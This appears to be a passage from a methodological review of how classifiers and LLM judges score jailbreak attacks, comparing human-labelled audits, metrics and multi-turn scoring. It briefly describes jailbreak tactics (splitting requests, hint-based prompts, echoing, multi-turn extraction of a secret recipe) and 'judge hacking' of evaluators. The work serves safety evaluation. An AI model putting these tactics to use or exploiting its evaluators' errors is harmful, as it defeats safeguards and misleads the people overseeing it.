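As a hypothetical example, suppose a judge flags at least one response for 90% of requests under Best-of-N, with a precision of 0.20, and for 50% under direct prompting, with a precision of 0.60. The corrected rates are 18% for Best-of-N and 30% for direct prompting, so the order reverses.

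This correction has a problem besides its inability to recover missed successes. It multiplies a rate per request by a precision per response, which is right only if each request has one positive to check. If a request has *N* positives and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is a real success is

$$1-(1-\text{precision})^N$$

With a precision of 0.20, that chance is 20% for one positive, 67% for five and 89% for ten. If every request flagged under Best-of-N had ten positives, the corrected rate for Best-of-N would be about 80% instead of 18%, and Best-of-N would probably still be the strongest attack.

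The researchers make a similar calculation and recommend collecting several positives per request instead of stopping at the first. For Best-of-N, they find that a single positive gives very little confidence that the attack succeeded. Several positives are better evidence unless the judge keeps repeating one mistake. If a request's ten positives are all right or all wrong, the corrected rate in the example returns to 18%. Judges' accuracy in the audit differed substantially between requests, which suggests that errors cluster, so reading a few positives for each request would be more informative than counting them.

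Asking the judge about the same attack again is a weaker check than a human audit. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, using two versions of Llama Guard as judges. Reported rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR's falling from 96% to 80%. The rates didn't fall at all when they set the judge's temperature to zero, which removed its randomness. Repetition had filtered out verdicts that varied by chance, but it can't correct a judge that consistently misreads a response.

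Their rule can also discard real successes. A judge with a 90% chance of recognising a successful attack on each try has only a 35% chance of recognising it ten times in a row. Monteuuis and colleagues had no human labels, so they couldn't tell from the drop in the rate how many of the lost successes were false. They also tested only ten requests, though the attacks kept the same order throughout.

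### When a judge's score guides the search

GCG-REINFORCE, unlike Best-of-N, uses a judge's ratings to improve its prompts. A suffix can raise the rating by making the response more harmful or by triggering one of the judge's errors. The researchers call triggering these errors "explicit judge hacking" and Best-of-N's accumulation of false positives "implicit judge hacking". They note that neither attack was designed to fool judges.

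JailJudge's ROC-AUC on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.64 for GCG and 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE, which fits this concern. The two attacks search in much the same way, but GCG-REINFORCE is guided by a judge, and JailJudge classified the responses it produced no better than random guessing. However, this is one judge on one target, and the gap is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

If an attack were learning to exploit a judge, its later positives should contain fewer real successes than its early ones. The researchers tracked several attacks throughout their searches and found no such pattern. Human ratings of harm and the judges' scores stayed roughly flat, and accuracy fluctuated without a trend. They suggest that the searches may be optimizing for noise in the judge instead of harm. But the share of StrongREJECT's positives that people rate as harmful is its precision, so the flat human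 ratings are at least as compatible with no growth in judge hacking.

The flat line is also compatible with optimisation making attacks more successful, because readers saw only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. An attack could go from one flagged response in 1,000 to one in two over its search while the average harm among flagged responses stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that this preselection probably explains why harm was already fairly high at the start. They favour a hypothesis from earlier work by some of the team, that attacks mainly break down a model's refusal and don't make what follows more harmful.

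A high score from the judge that guided the search is poor evidence that an attack works, even if the judge is usually strict. *REPRO* (2026), a method that evolves attack prompts, reports success rates of 100% with Qwen3 as the judge. On a sample of archived responses from five of its 36 targets, Qwen3 was stricter than other judges in most disagreements. The paper treats this as evidence against leniency, but not as conclusive, since some of the accepted attacks could still be false positives. A judge may wrongly accept very few ordinary responses, but a search that keeps whatever the judge accepts will accumulate such errors. Counting them requires a reference that played no part in the search.

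The same issue arises with an attack that only samples. Chouldechova and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the best of many responses. In one, the judge that decided success also picked the response, so a single false positive among all the responses was enough to count as a success. In the other, a separate scorer picked one response for the judge to evaluate. This gives the judge only one chance to produce a false positive, but the scorer may pass over a real success.

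### Why a panel of judges didn't help

Averaging several judges is an obvious remedy for noisy verdicts. The researchers averaged the four judges' scores and found no clear correlation between the average and the human ratings. They also defined a judge concordance score, which measures how far a panel agrees on a response. If *p* is the share of judges that flag it, the score is

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

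With four judges, the agreement score is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for an even split. For some requests the average score was close to 1, but the judges' shared verdict was usually wrong.

This is expected because the judges share errors, and averaging cancels only errors that differ between judges. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) found the same problem with newer judges. On an attack that hides harmful content in long scholarly answers from GPT-5, a GPT-5.2 judge gave a success rate of 90%, compared with about 65% from human labels. All the LLM judges in that test overestimated the rate and agreed strongly with each other, so a majority vote would have overestimated it too.

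Judges on a panel can also disagree for systematic reasons. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used seven judges and found low agreement among them, with a Fleiss' kappa (an extension of Cohen's kappa to several labellers) of about 0.23. StrongREJECT, which measures compliance, differed consistently from the Llama Guard models, which check for listed hazards. A majority vote on such a panel therefore depends partly on how many judges of each kind the researchers included.

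The concordance score can still flag responses for human review when judges disagree, without needing human labels, but it misses cases where all the judges are wrong.

The team built a dataset, JudgeStressTest, from those harder cases. It contains 971 responses from a balanced set on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. If this was the same balanced set of 2,746, independent judges with an average accuracy of 53% to 57% would have produced only about 590 to 740 such responses, which is further evidence that the judges' errors overlap. Developers can use the dataset to check whether a new judge avoids the same mistakes. However, some responses may be included because the human label is wrong, and a good judge would lose points on those.

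The second dataset, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, with an average accuracy of 70%. Part of the improvement comes from the selection itself, because even if all 100 requests were equally hard, the 41 with the highest measured accuracy would look easier on the same data. An independent set of labelled responses would give a fairer estimate.

Even 70% accuracy on balanced data means *r* − *f* is only 0.40. Removing requests that are hard to judge also changes what the benchmark measures. The researchers warn that existing evaluations may favour harms that are easy to classify and overlook subtler ones, a bias that ReliableBench could make worse.

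### The target matters as much as the attack

The audit does not show judges' errors rising steadily with an attack's sophistication. Direct prompting, the simplest of the five attacks, was among the hardest to judge on Llama-3.1-8B. It was easier to judge on Gemma-27B, and responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average. The 13-point difference for the HarmBench classifier is uncertain, but human checks in an earlier paper found a much larger effect of the target model.

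*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced the attack, reports HarmBench classifier false positives for text attacks of 1% on GPT-4o, 6% on Llama 3 8B, and 43% on a model defended with circuit breaking. These are almost certainly shares of the attempts the classifier marked as successful. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of failed attempts, thousands of tries per request would have produced a false positive on practically every request.

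The attack and the classifier were the same throughout, yet precision ranged from 57% to 99%. Circuit breaking trains a model to produce incoherent text when it encounters unsafe content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* predicts that such output would confuse judges further, but does not test any defences of this kind. For Gemini Flash, the share of false positives also varied with the form of the attack, from 3% with text to 14% with audio and 22% with images.

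These results also mean that the audit cannot provide a reliable single correction for Best-of-N, because the attack's reported success rate may be badly inflated on one target and nearly right on another. Comparisons between defended and undefended models are especially prone to error, because a defence that replaces refusals with incoherent text can add false positives.

Wherever the audit measures a distortion of the success rate, it finds inflation, because it covers only flagged responses. This doesn't mean that missed attacks are rare. To find out whether judges miss more successes as attacks adapt, people also have to label the responses that the judge rejected, as Wan and colleagues and Mu did.

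## Other human-labelled tests of classifiers and LLM judges, attack by attack

Gao tested detectors on human-labelled responses that include the ones they rejected, as did Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*.

Gao's 596 responses come from the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate their classifier. The responses cover many attacks and target models, and three people labelled each response. Gao tested the HarmBench classifier and three small, freely available LLM judges against the majority label.

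Suleymanov and colleagues had three annotators label 850 responses under a safety policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The responses come from eight jailbreaks and a set of ordinary instructions. The paper proposes a rival detector, CourtGuard, in which one agent argues that a response is unsafe, another defends it and a third decides, with written policies as evidence.

The table compares their pooled results with two of Wan and colleagues' detectors. The rates are calculated from the published counts. Each detector has a single threshold here, so its ROC-AUC is the average of its recall and the share of failed attacks it correctly rejects.

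| Study | Attacks (human success rate) | Detector | Reported rate | Precision | Recall | F1 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | HarmBench mix (45%) | HarmBench classifier | 53% | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| | | Phi-3.5-mini as judge | 36% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 8% | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| | | Qwen2.5-3B as judge | 3% | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
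| Wan and colleagues | GCG (5%) | HarmBench classifier | 3% | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| | | Llama Guard 3 | 6% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Suleymanov and colleagues | Eight jailbreaks and ordinary instructions (41%) | Llama Guard 3 | 49% | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| | | Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| | | WildGuard | 47% | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| | | JailJudge classifier | 36% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
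| | | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 41% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | | JailJudge multi-agent | 41% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | | CourtGuard | 45% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

### Classifier against LLM judge

On the same 596 responses, human labels give an attack success rate of 45%, the HarmBench classifier gives 53%, and Qwen2.5-3B gives 3%. Checking only the responses that the LLM judges flagged as successful attacks would make the judges look accurate. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was right on 47 of the 50 responses it flagged, but it missed 223 of the 270 successful attacks.

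Gao recommends reporting the attack success rate multiplied by the detector's precision. This works well for the classifier because it misses few successes, and its rate falls from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. As Gao acknowledges, the correction doesn't help the LLM judges. Qwen2.5-7B's rate, for example, goes from 8.4% to 7.9%.

Gao also recommends a dedicated classifier over an LLM judge, but the test gave the classifier an advantage. The classifier was scored on the set its developers built to validate it, while the judges were small models that used an untuned prompt and had to answer yes or no in their first word. The four LLM judges that Wan and colleagues tested had recall between 0.67 and 0.85, so recall of 0.06 or 0.17 is not typical of LLM judges.

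Gao's run also lets us estimate the accuracy of the original HarmBench classifier. Gao used a compressed copy, and its verdicts matched the ones stored with the benchmark on 98.7% of responses. Since the copy was 90% accurate, the original must have been between about 89% and 91% accurate on this set.

That figure doesn't carry over to other data. The HarmBench classifier's false positive rate was 16% on Gao's responses but below 1% on Wan and colleagues' GCG responses. A researcher who took Gao's error rates and used them to correct the 3.2% that the classifier reported for GCG would get

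$$\frac{0.032-0.16}{0.974-0.16}\approx -0.16$$

or a success rate of minus 16%. The human labels put it at 4.6%.

JailJudge's classifier may also benefit from being tested on its own dataset. In Suleymanov and colleagues' benchmark tests, it was 92% accurate on a sample of that dataset and 83% accurate on a sample from HarmBench.

Gao also found that deliberate changes to a response could mislead all four detectors, even though the harmful content was still there.

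### Recall on seven attacks

Gao's results pool all the attacks, but Suleymanov and colleagues also give recall for each one. Seven of their attacks have enough successes to be useful. Six of these targeted Llama 2 7B, so differences between them don't come from the target model. The seventh, which they call the adaptive attack, targeted Llama 2 70B. It uses the target's token probabilities to search for prompts. DrAttack splits a request into pieces, and Puzzler gives clues to the request without ever stating it. The number of human-labelled successes is in brackets.

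| Detector | AutoDAN (54) | GCG (40) | PAIR (33) | TAP (36) | Adaptive (50) | DrAttack (54) | Puzzler (74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| JailJudge classifier | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
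| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| JailJudge multi-agent | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| CourtGuard | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Recall does not consistently fall as attacks use more feedback. Llama Guard 3 caught 86% of the successes from the two automated text searches, GCG and AutoDAN, but only 68% of those from PAIR and TAP, which rewrite their prompts in response to the target. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Llama Guard 4 fell from 87% to 78% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard from 90% to 84%, but both drops could be due to chance. WildGuard hardly changed. The JailJudge classifier, JailJudge's multi-agent procedure and CourtGuard had slightly higher recall on PAIR and TAP.

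The largest drops are specific to particular pairs of detector and attack. Llama Guard 3 missed 62 of the 74 successes from Puzzler, and the JailJudge classifier missed 31, while two other detectors found all 74. Llama Guard 4 missed half of the adaptive attack's successes, while its predecessor, Llama Guard 3, missed three out of 50. This suggests that sophistication itself does not defeat detectors, because they would then tend to fail on the same attacks.

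Suleymanov and colleagues point out that the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma, a family of safety classifiers, missed most of the successes from TAP and the adaptive attack. But it also missed every success from AutoDAN and 34 of the 40 from GCG, so the problem isn't limited to the more elaborate attacks.

The table has no usable figures for a simple attack to compare with. The ready-made DAN templates would have worked, but their published column repeats AutoDAN's figures for every detector. This must be a copying error, because the pooled counts allow for only about four successful DAN attacks, not 54. The samples are also small, with 33 to 74 successes per attack, so a recall near 0.8 is uncertain by roughly ±9 to 14 percentage points.

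The target model may matter as much as the attack here too. Suleymanov and colleagues made a second set of 50 successes with a modified version of the adaptive attack and responses from DeepSeek R1. Llama Guard 4 detected 48 of these, compared with 25 of the 50 from Llama 2 70B. Both the attack and the target changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it does show that a single recall figure can't describe Llama Guard 4's performance on all "adaptive attacks".

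### What the errors do to the ranking of attacks

False positives also varied between attacks. The next table gives the success rate each detector would report for the six attacks on Llama 2 7B.

| Detector | Puzzler | AutoDAN | DrAttack | GCG | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 74% | 54% | 54% | 40% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 78% | 52% | 55% | 42% | 34% | 31% |
| CourtGuard | 86% | 55% | 63% | 39% | 41% | 41% |
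| WildGuard | 86% | 60% | 50% | 51% | 44% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66% | 53% | 56% | 54% | 43% | 42% |
| JailJudge classifier | 52% | 50% | 45% | 32% | 37% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13% | 76% | 50% | 89% | 63% | 61% |

By human labels, Puzzler is the strongest of the six attacks and GCG is fourth. Llama Guard 3 ranks GCG above Puzzler, with attack success rates of 89% and 13%. It missed most of Puzzler's successes and wrongly flagged 51 of GCG's 60 failures as successes. This is a real example of the hypothetical ranking flip described earlier, and it required both kinds of error.

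The other detectors all rank Puzzler first, but they are less reliable on smaller differences between attacks. For example, WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 both rate GCG about as strong as DrAttack, though GCG scores 14 points lower on the human labels.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model that reads a written policy before judging, comes within four points of the human rate on every attack. Suleymanov and colleagues gave it the MLCommons policy that the annotators had used, which they say makes its good performance unsurprising. The result also supports giving a judge the same definition of success as the annotators.

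CourtGuard's lead is small. It classified 780 of the 850 responses correctly, one fewer than both GPT-OSS-Safeguard and JailJudge's multi-agent procedure. CourtGuard caught more of the successful attacks but also wrongly flagged more of the failed ones.

Llama Guard 3's 85% false positive rate on GCG in Suleymanov and colleagues' test is probably due more to the set-up than to the attack. When Wan and colleagues ran it on GCG responses, half of them from Llama 2 7B, its false positive rate was about 2%. Suleymanov and colleagues gave it the request and the response as one block of text, so it may have reacted to the harmful request even when the model had declined. The same detector can therefore behave very differently in two papers that test the same attack.

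JailJudge's classifier also scored differently across two tests. In the audit limited to responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, its ROC-AUC on GCG responses from Llama 3.1 was only 0.64. On Suleymanov and colleagues' GCG responses, it found 31 of 40 successes and wrongly flagged one of 60 failures, for a ROC-AUC of 0.88. The target models differ, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that preselection made the judges in that audit look worse than they are on ordinary responses.

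### LLM judges that seem to fail on PAIR and TAP

The paper also seems at first to have strong evidence that LLM judges fail on adaptive attacks. Suleymanov and colleagues tested several simpler ways of prompting Llama 3 70B and GPT-OSS-20B, including a single prompt, a prompt that calls for reasoning, and a vote among several agents. The plain Llama prompt did badly almost everywhere. The other five judges were right on 89% to 96% of the GCG responses, but on only 57% to 64% of those from PAIR, 53% to 58% of those from TAP, and about half of those from DrAttack.

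The errors are very odd, though. On TAP, the reasoning judge built on Llama flagged 36 responses, as many as the human readers did, but only 15 were the same responses. Picking 36 at random would give about 13 matches. On DrAttack, it flagged 55 responses and the readers flagged 54, with 30 in common, which is what chance would give. The other four judges also agreed with the readers at about chance level on DrAttack, and only slightly above it on PAIR and TAP.

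A judge that can't understand a kind of response would be expected to flag too many or too few. Flagging the right number of responses but the wrong ones looks more like a bookkeeping problem, such as verdicts matched to the wrong responses. The two models can evidently judge this material, because JailJudge's multi-agent procedure, running on the same models, was right on 85% and 91% of the TAP responses. Some judges also returned verdicts that the software couldn't parse, which could explain part of the drop if they were counted as errors. These figures shouldn't count as evidence that adaptive attacks fool LLM judges until someone has checked the records.

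Suleymanov and colleagues write that standard LLM judges drop below a recall of 0.50 on the Puzzler attack, and that only the multi-agent and policy-based methods stay above 0.90. But four of the six standard judges and WildGuard are above 0.90 in their own figures.

The human labels are also least certain for Puzzler. All three annotators agreed on only 64% of its responses (Fleiss' kappa 0.48), compared with 90% for TAP and 93% for PAIR. An attack that works through hints tends to get answers that are only indirectly harmful, so some of the detectors' "errors" on Puzzler are probably responses on which readers could reasonably disagree.

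### When F1 is zero for every detector

Suleymanov and colleagues summarise each attack with accuracy and F1. F1 is misleading for Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions, because none of the 100 responses was harmful. WildGuard flagged none of them, so its accuracy is 100%, but its precision and recall are both zero divided by zero, and the paper reports its F1 as 0. The plain Llama judge, with an accuracy of 67%, also gets 0. Averaging F1 over the nine columns would include a 0 for every detector, even though most of them passed this test.

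The adaptive attack has the opposite problem, because all 50 of its responses were successes. False positives are impossible there, so any detector that flags at least one response has a precision of 1, and accuracy equals recall. A detector that flagged every response would get perfect accuracy and F1.

F1 depends on prevalence, and these two columns show the extremes. WildGuard's F1 is 0 on Alpaca and 0.99 on the adaptive attack, so a researcher who compared the two might wrongly conclude that it works only on sophisticated attacks.

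### HAJailBench

HAJailBench, from *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), is the largest set of human labels that covers a wide range of attacks. It has 11,100 labelled responses to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, with 12 attack settings and 11 target models. Annotators scored each response from 1 to 10 by how much it would help someone cause harm.

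By these labels, direct requests succeeded 5% of the time, GCG 7%, PAIR and TAP 19% each, and Actor, a multi-turn attack, 59%. Because the success rates differ this much, Llama Guard 4's pooled error rates from the CourtGuard paper would give it an F1 of about 0.31 on the direct requests and 0.83 on Actor.

Lin and colleagues give each judge's agreement with the human labels as a kappa over the whole benchmark.

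| Judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 |
| Lin and colleagues' debate system, on Qwen3-14B | 0.73 |
| JailJudge's multi-agent procedure, on Qwen3-14B | 0.55 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.05 |
| Llama Guard 3 | −0.01 |

The LLM judges did far better than the dedicated classifiers, which is the reverse of Gao's finding. The two studies tested different models, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they undermine any general advice to prefer one type of detector.

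Llama Guard 3's kappa with human labels was 0.79 on Wan and colleagues' GCG responses, and its counts in the CourtGuard paper imply 0.28. On HAJailBench, its agreement was no better than chance. ShieldGemma 9B was the best of the dedicated classifiers on HAJailBench but found only 12 of 345 successful attacks in the CourtGuard paper. Differences in attacks, targets, prompts and labelling criteria could all contribute to these gaps, but none of the studies varied them one at a time.

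GPT-4o's first place should be discounted somewhat, because its scores helped determine which human labels were reviewed. One annotator scored each response first. If that score and the scores from GPT-4o and a DeepSeek judge spanned more than two points, two more annotators reviewed the response without seeing the models' scores. A mistake by the first annotator would therefore trigger a review, and probably be corrected, if both models avoided it, but would go unreviewed if both models made it too. Both outcomes raise GPT-4o's agreement with the final labels, and a judge outside the process benefits less. People assigned every final label, so the effect may be small, but Lin and colleagues don't measure it.

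The debate system is the paper's own proposal, as CourtGuard is in the other study. Its kappa was 0.57 without debate and peaked at 0.73 with three rounds. Lin and colleagues estimate that it costs less than half as much per response as GPT-4o.

Both new systems still contain a keyword detector. CourtGuard labels a response safe without a debate if it finds an explicit refusal phrase. Lin and colleagues' system does the same for short responses that contain words such as "sorry" or "cannot". Any successful attack that the keyword detector labels safe therefore never reaches the debate.

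HAJailBench is well suited to testing whether recall falls as attacks become more sophisticated, because it applies one labelling process to direct requests, optimised text, rewritten prompts and conversations, but the published comparison of judges doesn't break results down by attack. A kappa for each attack would be hard to interpret because success rates range from 5% to 59%, so it would be more useful to publish each attack's recall and false positive rate separately.

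### Responses that readers couldn't classify

Most of these comparisons label each response as either a success or a failure, which can hide many ambiguous cases. In the audit in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, the readers' final labels were 58 harmful, 74 safe and 108 ambiguous.

On the 132 clear responses, the HarmBench classifier was right on 88, GPT-4o on 103 and Llama Guard 3 on 102. A difference of one response gives no reason to prefer GPT-4o to Llama Guard 3. On HAJailBench, however, GPT-4o came first by a wide margin and Llama Guard 3 had a kappa near zero.

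All three scores are probably lower than they would be on a random sample, because the audit oversampled responses on which automatic judges disagreed. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on those responses is 50%, however accurate they are elsewhere. Oversampling disagreements also tends to bring the two judges' scores closer together.

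The full test had 720 responses from four target models and three attacks. The overall attack success rate was 40% when judged by Llama Guard, 43% by GPT-4o and 33% by the HarmBench classifier. Llama Guard and GPT-4o classified 12% of responses differently, but the differences went in both directions, so their overall rates were only three points apart.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* also reports ROC-AUC for a keyword refusal score, separately for each target and attack. It ranged from 0.54 for Qwen 2.5 to 0.86 for Llama 3.1 on GCG responses, and from 0.63 for Mistral to 0.83 for Gemma 2 on DeepInception responses. The figures again vary more across targets than between the two attacks, which average 0.70 and 0.75. But they treat Llama Guard's verdict as the correct label, so a low figure could mean that either detector was wrong.

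The human audit has no breakdown by attack, so it can't show whether ambiguous responses become more common as attacks get more sophisticated. If they do, a detector could appear to get worse because more of the responses are ambiguous. In the audited sample, counting all 108 ambiguous responses as failures gives a success rate of 24%, and counting them as successes gives 69%. This 45-point difference comes entirely from how readers treat partial answers, though neither number estimates a real success rate because the sample isn't representative.

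## Multi-turn conversations and agents that use tools

When an attack takes several turns, researchers have to decide which replies the detector reads, and that decision alone can change the recorded result from success to failure.

### What the detector reads

Suppose a bakery tells its chatbot to keep its ginger biscuit recipe secret, and an attacker wants the recipe. The attacker mentions an allergy, and the chatbot lists the ingredients. The attacker then asks how much of each to buy for 24 biscuits, and the chatbot gives the weights. When the attacker complains that home-made biscuits go soft, the chatbot recommends baking them for 12 minutes at 180 °C. Finally the attacker asks which tea goes well with ginger, and the chatbot suggests Assam.

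Let *q* be the request for the recipe, *r*ₜ the reply in turn *t*, *T* the number of turns and *H* the whole transcript. A detector *E* can score the last reply, each reply separately, or the transcript:

$$E(q, r_T) \qquad\quad \max_{t}\, E(q, r_t) \qquad\quad E(q, H)$$

| What the detector reads | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply | Failure | It only mentions tea |
| Each reply separately, where one flag is enough | Failure | No single reply contains the recipe |
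| Whole transcript | Success | The ingredients, weights and baking time are all there |

If the chatbot had given the full recipe in the second turn and then moved on to tea, scoring each reply would have caught the recipe, but scoring only the last reply would still have missed it.

Some replies can't be judged without the message before them. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a tactic that professional red teamers use called "echoing", in which they ask the model to repeat, confirm or expand on a harmful statement. If the attacker guesses at a dangerous recipe and the chatbot answers "Yes, exactly", the reply confirms the recipe, but a detector that reads only the reply has nothing to flag.

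A detector that reads the whole transcript avoids this problem, but it also reads the attacker's own text. If the chatbot answers the guess with "I can't comment on that", the transcript still contains the attacker's full recipe, and the detector may flag it. Llama Guard 3 may have made this kind of mistake on GCG responses when Suleymanov and colleagues gave it the request and the response as one block.

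Scoring each reply separately gives the detector more chances of a false positive, as repeated tries at one request do.

Published tests differ in what their detectors read. Feng and colleagues score only the last reply. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) scores every reply without showing the judges the earlier ones, and stops at the first success. Li and colleagues run GPT-4o on every reply and flag the conversation if any reply is flagged. *MT-JailBench* defines the judge's input as either one response or the conversation history, but its main procedure scores one response at a time. All of these judges could miss the biscuit recipe unless they counted a partial answer as a success.

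Jailbreaks in which no single reply is harmful may be uncommon in practice. GPT-4o flagged at least one reply in 88% to 94% of the multi-turn jailbreaks that Li and colleagues' human reviewers had approved, depending on the target. If those flags were right, at most about 12% of the jailbreaks depended on harm spread over several replies. However, the attackers were trying to get an answer to one specific request, which favours conversations that end in a complete answer. An attacker who only wanted the information would not need the model to put it all in one reply.

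### When a conversation drifts

A conversation can also drift so far from the original harmful request that the model can answer the final question fully without providing the help first requested. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the original request was for a tutorial on identity theft, but the final question was how a famous fraudster's techniques had influenced modern security practices.

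Such an answer contains no refusal, so a keyword list counts it as a success. A judge that receives only the attacker's latest message as "the request" may do the same, since the model complied with that message. Only a detector that compares the answer with the original request can recognise the drift.

Feng and colleagues scored the final replies of GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with a keyword list, the HarmBench classifier and an LLM judge. The table gives success rates on AdvBench requests, with one attempt at each. SEMA is their own attack.

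| Attack | Turns | Keyword list | HarmBench classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | Several | 88.3% | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| SEMA | Several | 62.7% | 57.7% | 36.0% |
| Crescendo | Several | 58.5% | 40.2% | 21.2% |
| X-Teaming | Several | 45.6% | 30.2% | 15.0% |
| Chain of Attack | Several | 42.1% | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| GOAT | Several | 36.2% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| FlipAttack | One | 31.0% | 24.8% | 3.7% |
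| Foot-in-the-Door | Several | 21.5% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | One | 13.9% | 9.8% | 2.9% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | Several | 10.0% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| ADV-LLM | One | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The keyword list gives the highest rate for every attack except ADV-LLM, which almost never worked. It also ranks ActorAttack first by a wide margin, while the HarmBench classifier ranks it fifth and the LLM judge ranks it fourth. Feng and colleagues attribute ActorAttack's drop to drift.

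The HarmBench classifier's results suggest that keyword lists produce more false positives on multi-turn attacks than on single-turn ones, but the LLM judge's results don't. The classifier's attack success rate is 80% of the keyword rate for FlipAttack and 71% for Jailbreak-R1, which both take one turn. For the eight multi-turn attacks, it ranges from 15% to 92% of the keyword rate and is below 40% for five of them. The LLM judge's rate is only 12% of the keyword rate for FlipAttack and 21% for Jailbreak-R1, well within its 5% to 57% range for the multi-turn attacks. Without human labels, these results can't show which reference is better.

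The test may also have made drift worse than in a live attack. By default, the messages for the interactive attacks were generated in conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, so GPT-oss-20B probably received fixed scripts, with follow-up questions that responded to GPT-4.1-mini's answers.

Drift becomes extreme when the keyword list guides the attack. Feng and colleagues trained an attack model by rewarding it whenever the keyword list found no refusal in the target's reply. The attack model learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The target never refused, so the success rate was 100% by the keyword list and 0% by the LLM judge.

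The attack model can also drift without any such reward. In early tests with 30 turns, Owiredu-Ashley's attack model began to copy the target's friendly tone after about 15 turns. By turn 20 it was thanking the target for its "thoughtful insights" and had stopped asking for anything harmful. A keyword list would count the target's polite reply as a successful attack. A researcher who used a good judge might instead credit the target with resisting an attack that had already stopped.

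### Can a judge work out what the attacker wanted?

A judge that doesn't receive the original request has to infer it from the conversation. *ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six language models do this on 2,817 multi-turn jailbreaks. Each model read a conversation, stated the attacker's aim in one sentence and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 then rated how closely the answer matched the aim recorded in the dataset, and a rating of 0.66 or more counted as correct.

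The models recovered the aim in 47% to 61% of conversations. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 did best, with no significant differences between them.

These figures may be too high because the detector makes errors. Kim and colleagues chose the 0.66 threshold by comparing GPT-4.1's ratings with expert labels on 300 answers. At that threshold, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.97, so it counted about 18% more answers as correct than the experts did. If it overcounted by the same proportion on the full benchmark, the real range would be roughly 40% to 52%. This adjustment is rough because the 300 answers were not a simple random sample and precision depends on the share of answers that are correct.

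The source of the conversations mattered far more than the choice of model:

| Dataset | How the conversations came about | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack600 | A program expanded single requests into several turns | 24% |
| SafeMTData 1K | A mixture of methods | 57% |
| MHJ | Human red teamers wrote them | 81% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that automated obfuscation is especially hard for judges, but the comparison doesn't rule out drift as another explanation. If the program strayed from the original request while expanding it, the recorded aim may no longer match the request in the conversation, and a careful human reader might fail as well.

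The models were also often wrong when they stated high confidence. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.90, the share of errors ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 48% for Qwen3. At 0.95, it ranged from 6% to 40%. A researcher who sent only the low-confidence cases to human readers would still miss many errors, and the number missed would depend heavily on the model.

Accuracy rose with transcript length for all six models, but the transcripts were short. The longest quarter began at about 4,000 characters, or some 700 words, and a single detailed chatbot answer can be longer than that. The public version of MHJ leaves out the models' replies, so for those conversations the judges probably read only the attacker's side. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a judge would find one harmful passage in ten long answers.

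The benchmark also doesn't measure how well judges detect harm. In most red-teaming studies, the researchers know the original request and can give it to the judge, which removes the problem. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this where possible. The benchmark is more relevant to safety classifiers that get only a transcript, and to judges that treat the attacker's latest message as the request.

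### Three judges on 15 conversations

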